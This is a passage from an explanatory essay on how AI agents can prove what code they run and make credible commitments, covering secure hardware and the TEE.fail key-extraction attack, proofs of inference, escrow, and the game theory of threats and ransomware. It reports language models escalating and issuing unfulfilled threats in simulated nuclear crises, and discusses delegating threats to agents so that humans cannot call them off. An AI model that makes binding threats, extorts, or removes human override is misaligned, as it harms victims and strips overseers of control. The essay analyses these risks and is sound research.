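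2. The program receives a message, produces a reply and computes a hash of the two together.
3. The hardware issues a certificate that contains both hashes and signs it with a protected key.
4. The user checks the signature, and checks that the hashes match the public program, the message and the reply.

The researchers tried altering the filter, the certificate and the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. The protected environment made the system 25–38% slower, and issuing a certificate took another tenth of a second. Renting the machine cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01, mainly because the protected environment needed more memory. The slowdown can be smaller for large models, for which Schlegel and Sun cite an overhead of at most 7% on recent Nvidia chips.

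A valid certificate does not show that the agent is safe or honest. The content filter that Jin and colleagues tested missed 46% of unsafe messages, and a malicious developer could study its public code to get past it. Their agent also sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the certificate covered the program that called the model but not the model itself. *AI Identity* (2026) notes more generally that secure hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives. Ordinary digital credentials establish even less, because an agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes.

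If the company keeps its program secret, A cannot tell from the hash alone what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes auditing the secret code inside the protected environment, which links the audit result to the code's hash. When the agent later presents a certificate with the same hash, A knows that it is dealing with the audited program.

All of this assumes that nobody has broken into the hardware. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Attackers could use such keys to run AI models without protection while appearing to run them securely on Nvidia chips. The device uses cheap, widely available parts, and according to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by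 the consultancy noze, notes that Nvidia does not claim its H100 chip protects against sophisticated physical attacks.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which would stop most outside hackers. But A needs protection from the company itself, which has physical access to its own servers. The two sides could run their agents on a cloud service that neither controls, but they would then have to trust that service.

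### Cryptographic proofs

Mathematical proofs can remove the need to trust a chip maker. The company running the model first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, which it cannot later change. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that those weights produced that answer from that input without revealing the weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes far more computing than producing the answer.

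The time needed to prove that a model produced an answer is falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights (a token is a word or part of a word). It assumed a separate proof for every token, while newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list a system by the start-up Attestable that handles 53 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, for a model with 31 billion weights. The system is limited to 16,000 tokens and rounds some of the model's calculations to whole numbers. noze found that, as of August 2026, the company had not named its proof method, which a cautious counterparty would want to know.

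Checks that need less computation give up some certainty or secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals only a small part for checking. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. But the lightweight proof was almost 20 times larger than the full one and revealed some of the weights, and checking a small part of the calculation can miss a change elsewhere. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines secure hardware with a dispute procedure and random proofs, which added about $0.07 per query in simulations. At that rate, a negotiation with 20 queries would cost an extra $1.40, which is trivial for a supplier contract but noticeable for the sale of a $65 bicycle.

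A proof about one answer does not show what the same weights will produce tomorrow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a proof that some program is safe does not show that A is talking to that program. A proof also does not bind the owner. The company could prove that its agent decided to send real data, then send junk.

### Smart contracts and escrow

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Its creator normally loses control of it once it is running, and anyone can read it. If the company puts a deposit into a smart contract and would forfeit it by cheating, A needs to understand only that short program, not B's neural network. An ordinary escrow service can hold the deposit instead if both sides trust the people who run it.

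A smart contract can hold digital money and check a file against a hash, but it cannot detect whether a bicycle has arrived. Someone has to report that, and whoever does may be mistaken or dishonest.

| | Shows which code is running | Prevents replacement | Shows what the agent will do | Stops the owner overruling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the keys are safe | No, but a new check can reveal it | No | Only for assets that the program alone controls |
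| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for one calculation | No, but a new proof can reveal it | No | No |
| Smart contract | Yes, for the contract | Yes, unless its code allows changes | Only what the contract will do | Yes, for the assets it holds |
| Escrow service | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, for the assets it holds |

Escrow and smart contracts are therefore the most useful of these tools when the prize is money or data that someone else can hold. They are less useful when what matters, such as an army or a computer system, stays under its owner's control.

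### Why capable agents might still lack these tools

Clifton gives three reasons why even advanced AI systems might be unable to make credible commitments or prove what they know.

Competition may leave developers no time to make their systems transparent. If a transparent system takes longer to build, a developer that builds one may fall behind a rival that does not. Both might prefer all systems to be transparent, yet each could gain by skipping the work. They would therefore need some way to commit to transparency before they built the systems that make commitments possible.

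An AI may also become able to start a destructive conflict before it gains abilities that would help it cooperate, such as examining a rival's inner workings, redesigning itself or foreseeing its own future conflicts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested sometimes escalated, even when they had peaceful options. The paper also reports that methods in which agents read each other's code had yet to find practical applications. Both points fit Clifton's concern, but the models tested are now old, and escalating in a simulation doesn't show that they could start a real war.

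The last reason is that verification may take too much computing. Suppose A could learn how willing B is to fight only by simulating B for an hour. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a model's training takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving that the simulation was genuine would take about six weeks. Better methods should reduce the ratio, but more capable systems may take longer to simulate.

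Competition and missing abilities matter most while AI systems are still developing, but the limits of computing could last.

### Credible threats

A device that makes an agent's promises credible can do the same for its threats. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a game in which B has a coin and can give it to A. A can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without a commitment device, B keeps the coin, because A would not destroy itself over a coin. But if A first binds itself to start the war unless it gets the coin, B hands it over and A never has to carry out the threat.

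Ransomware is a more ordinary example. Suppose A has locked files worth $200 to B and demands $150 to restore them, threatening to destroy them if B refuses. Destroying them would cost A $10 in effort and risk and gain it nothing, so B might not believe the threat. If A instead hands the threat to a program it cannot stop, B loses $200 by refusing and $150 by paying, so B pays.

A's promise to restore the files also has to be credible. If B thought there was only a 50% chance of getting them back after paying, paying would cost $150 + 0.5 × $200 = $250 on average, and B would refuse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore warns that ransomware would become more effective if hackers could commit to restoring the data.

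B could defend itself by visibly binding itself never to pay, but A might commit first. Landis and Schwartzbach use the example of a new British prime minister, who writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate can deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already bound itself to attack if the prime minister orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then provoke an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable.

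Commitments can let a seller use an escrow contract to harm an honest buyer. In one design that Landis and Schwartzbach studied, the buyer and seller of a digital file both pay deposits, and the buyer loses its deposit if it falsely disputes the delivery. Suppose the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. In an honest trade, the buyer would gain $40. But the seller can use a second contract to commit to sending the file only if the buyer has bound itself to dispute the delivery. The buyer complies because it still gains $20 after losing its deposit, and it would gain nothing if the seller sent the wrong file.

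The seller earns no more from this attack, so it would have to want to harm the buyer. A second design prevents the attack by sending disputes to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, so forcing the buyer to make a false dispute could cost the seller money. Landis and Schwartzbach found an efficient way to test for such attacks when there are two agents who can see every earlier move, but proved that testing can be computationally intractable with more agents.

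### Taking people out of the decision

A threat is less credible if someone can call it off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this gives people a reason to delegate threats to AI agents. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some survey evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems may make nuclear threats more credible or effective.

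Automation also makes mistakes harder to stop. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Being able to override a system therefore doesn't guarantee that people will stop its mistakes, but without an override they have no chance to.

Language models' threats have not been very effective so far. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models made 285 conditional threats, and their opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 threats and consistently failed to carry them out. Claude made 34 and matched its words to its actions more closely, but its threats preceded de-escalation only slightly more often (29% compared with 27%). A commitment device that forced the models to carry out their threats might have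 made opponents give way more often, but the models would have had to escalate whenever opponents did not.

### Can a little credibility be worse than none?

Clifton argues that a partial improvement in credibility could increase the total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate them. Clifton's evidence is unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. A simple extension of the ransomware example shows how this could happen.

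Suppose half of A's victims would lose $200 if A destroyed their files and the other half would lose $60, and A cannot tell them apart. A's commitment device works with probability c. If it fails, A backs down. Victims with $200 at stake will pay up to 200c, and the others will pay up to 60c. A can demand 60c and collect it from everyone, or demand 200c and collect it from half of them. After allowing for the $10 cost of destroying files, the larger demand earns A an average of

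0.5 × 200c − 0.5 × 10c = 95c,

so A chooses it. Victims with $60 at stake refuse, and A destroys their files with probability c. This wastes $70 each time, counting A's own cost, for an average loss of 0.5 × 70c = 35c per victim.

If threats had no credibility, nobody would pay and A would have no reason to make them. The average loss is $7 at c = 0.2 and $28 at c = 0.8. Even perfect credibility would not eliminate the loss, because A still would not know how much each victim stood to lose. If A knew that too, it could demand just under that amount, $60 or $200, and every victim would pay. This outcome would be efficient because nothing would be destroyed, but it would be terrible for the victims, who would pay almost $130 on average.

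The same device might not yet be reliable enough to help honest agents. If cheaters in the data swap lose their deposit of 1.5 with probability c, the deposit prevents cheating only when c is above two thirds. If a new device raised c from 0 to 0.5, the agents would still cheat each other, and the average loss from ransomware would rise from nothing to $17.50. Larger deposits would work at lower values of c, so the balance between benefit and harm depends on how much honest agents can afford to deposit.

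Credibility can also increase losses in bargaining without extortion. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two sides that can each try to bind themselves to a demand at a small cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability q < 1, the model predicts conflict with probability q². Raising q from 30% to 90% therefore raises the risk of conflict from 9% to 81%. In the earlier $100 game, the risk stopped rising at 16% because an agent could still get $30 by yielding. Here, each side tries to claim everything, so the other gives up almost nothing by doing the same.

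If commitments never fail, their model also allows two outcomes without conflict, in which one side gets everything. In other theories too, unreliable commitments can be especially harmful. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes Crawford's finding that if bargainers are unlikely to lose much by backing down, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone must approve a deal, efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. When a majority can approve it, every equilibrium is efficient.

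People do better with fully reliable commitments than theory predicts for selfish bargainers. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One person proposed a split and the other could reject it, leaving the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In some versions, one or both could first bind themselves to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, but responders usually demanded about half. In later rounds, pairs with commitments captured almost all the available gains, while pairs without them lost a significant amount. Because the commitments never failed, the experiment does not test Clifton's claim about partial improvements.

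The harm also depends on which commitments agents can make. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests restricting commitments in dangerous settings and giving agents lasting identities so that they can build reputations. An escrow service could accept deposits that agents forfeit if they break a trade agreement, but refuse deposits that they forfeit if they don't carry out a threat. A public blockchain may have nobody who can refuse deposits of the second kind. Human control can make an agent's promises less credible, because a person who can call off its threats may also be able to call off its promises.
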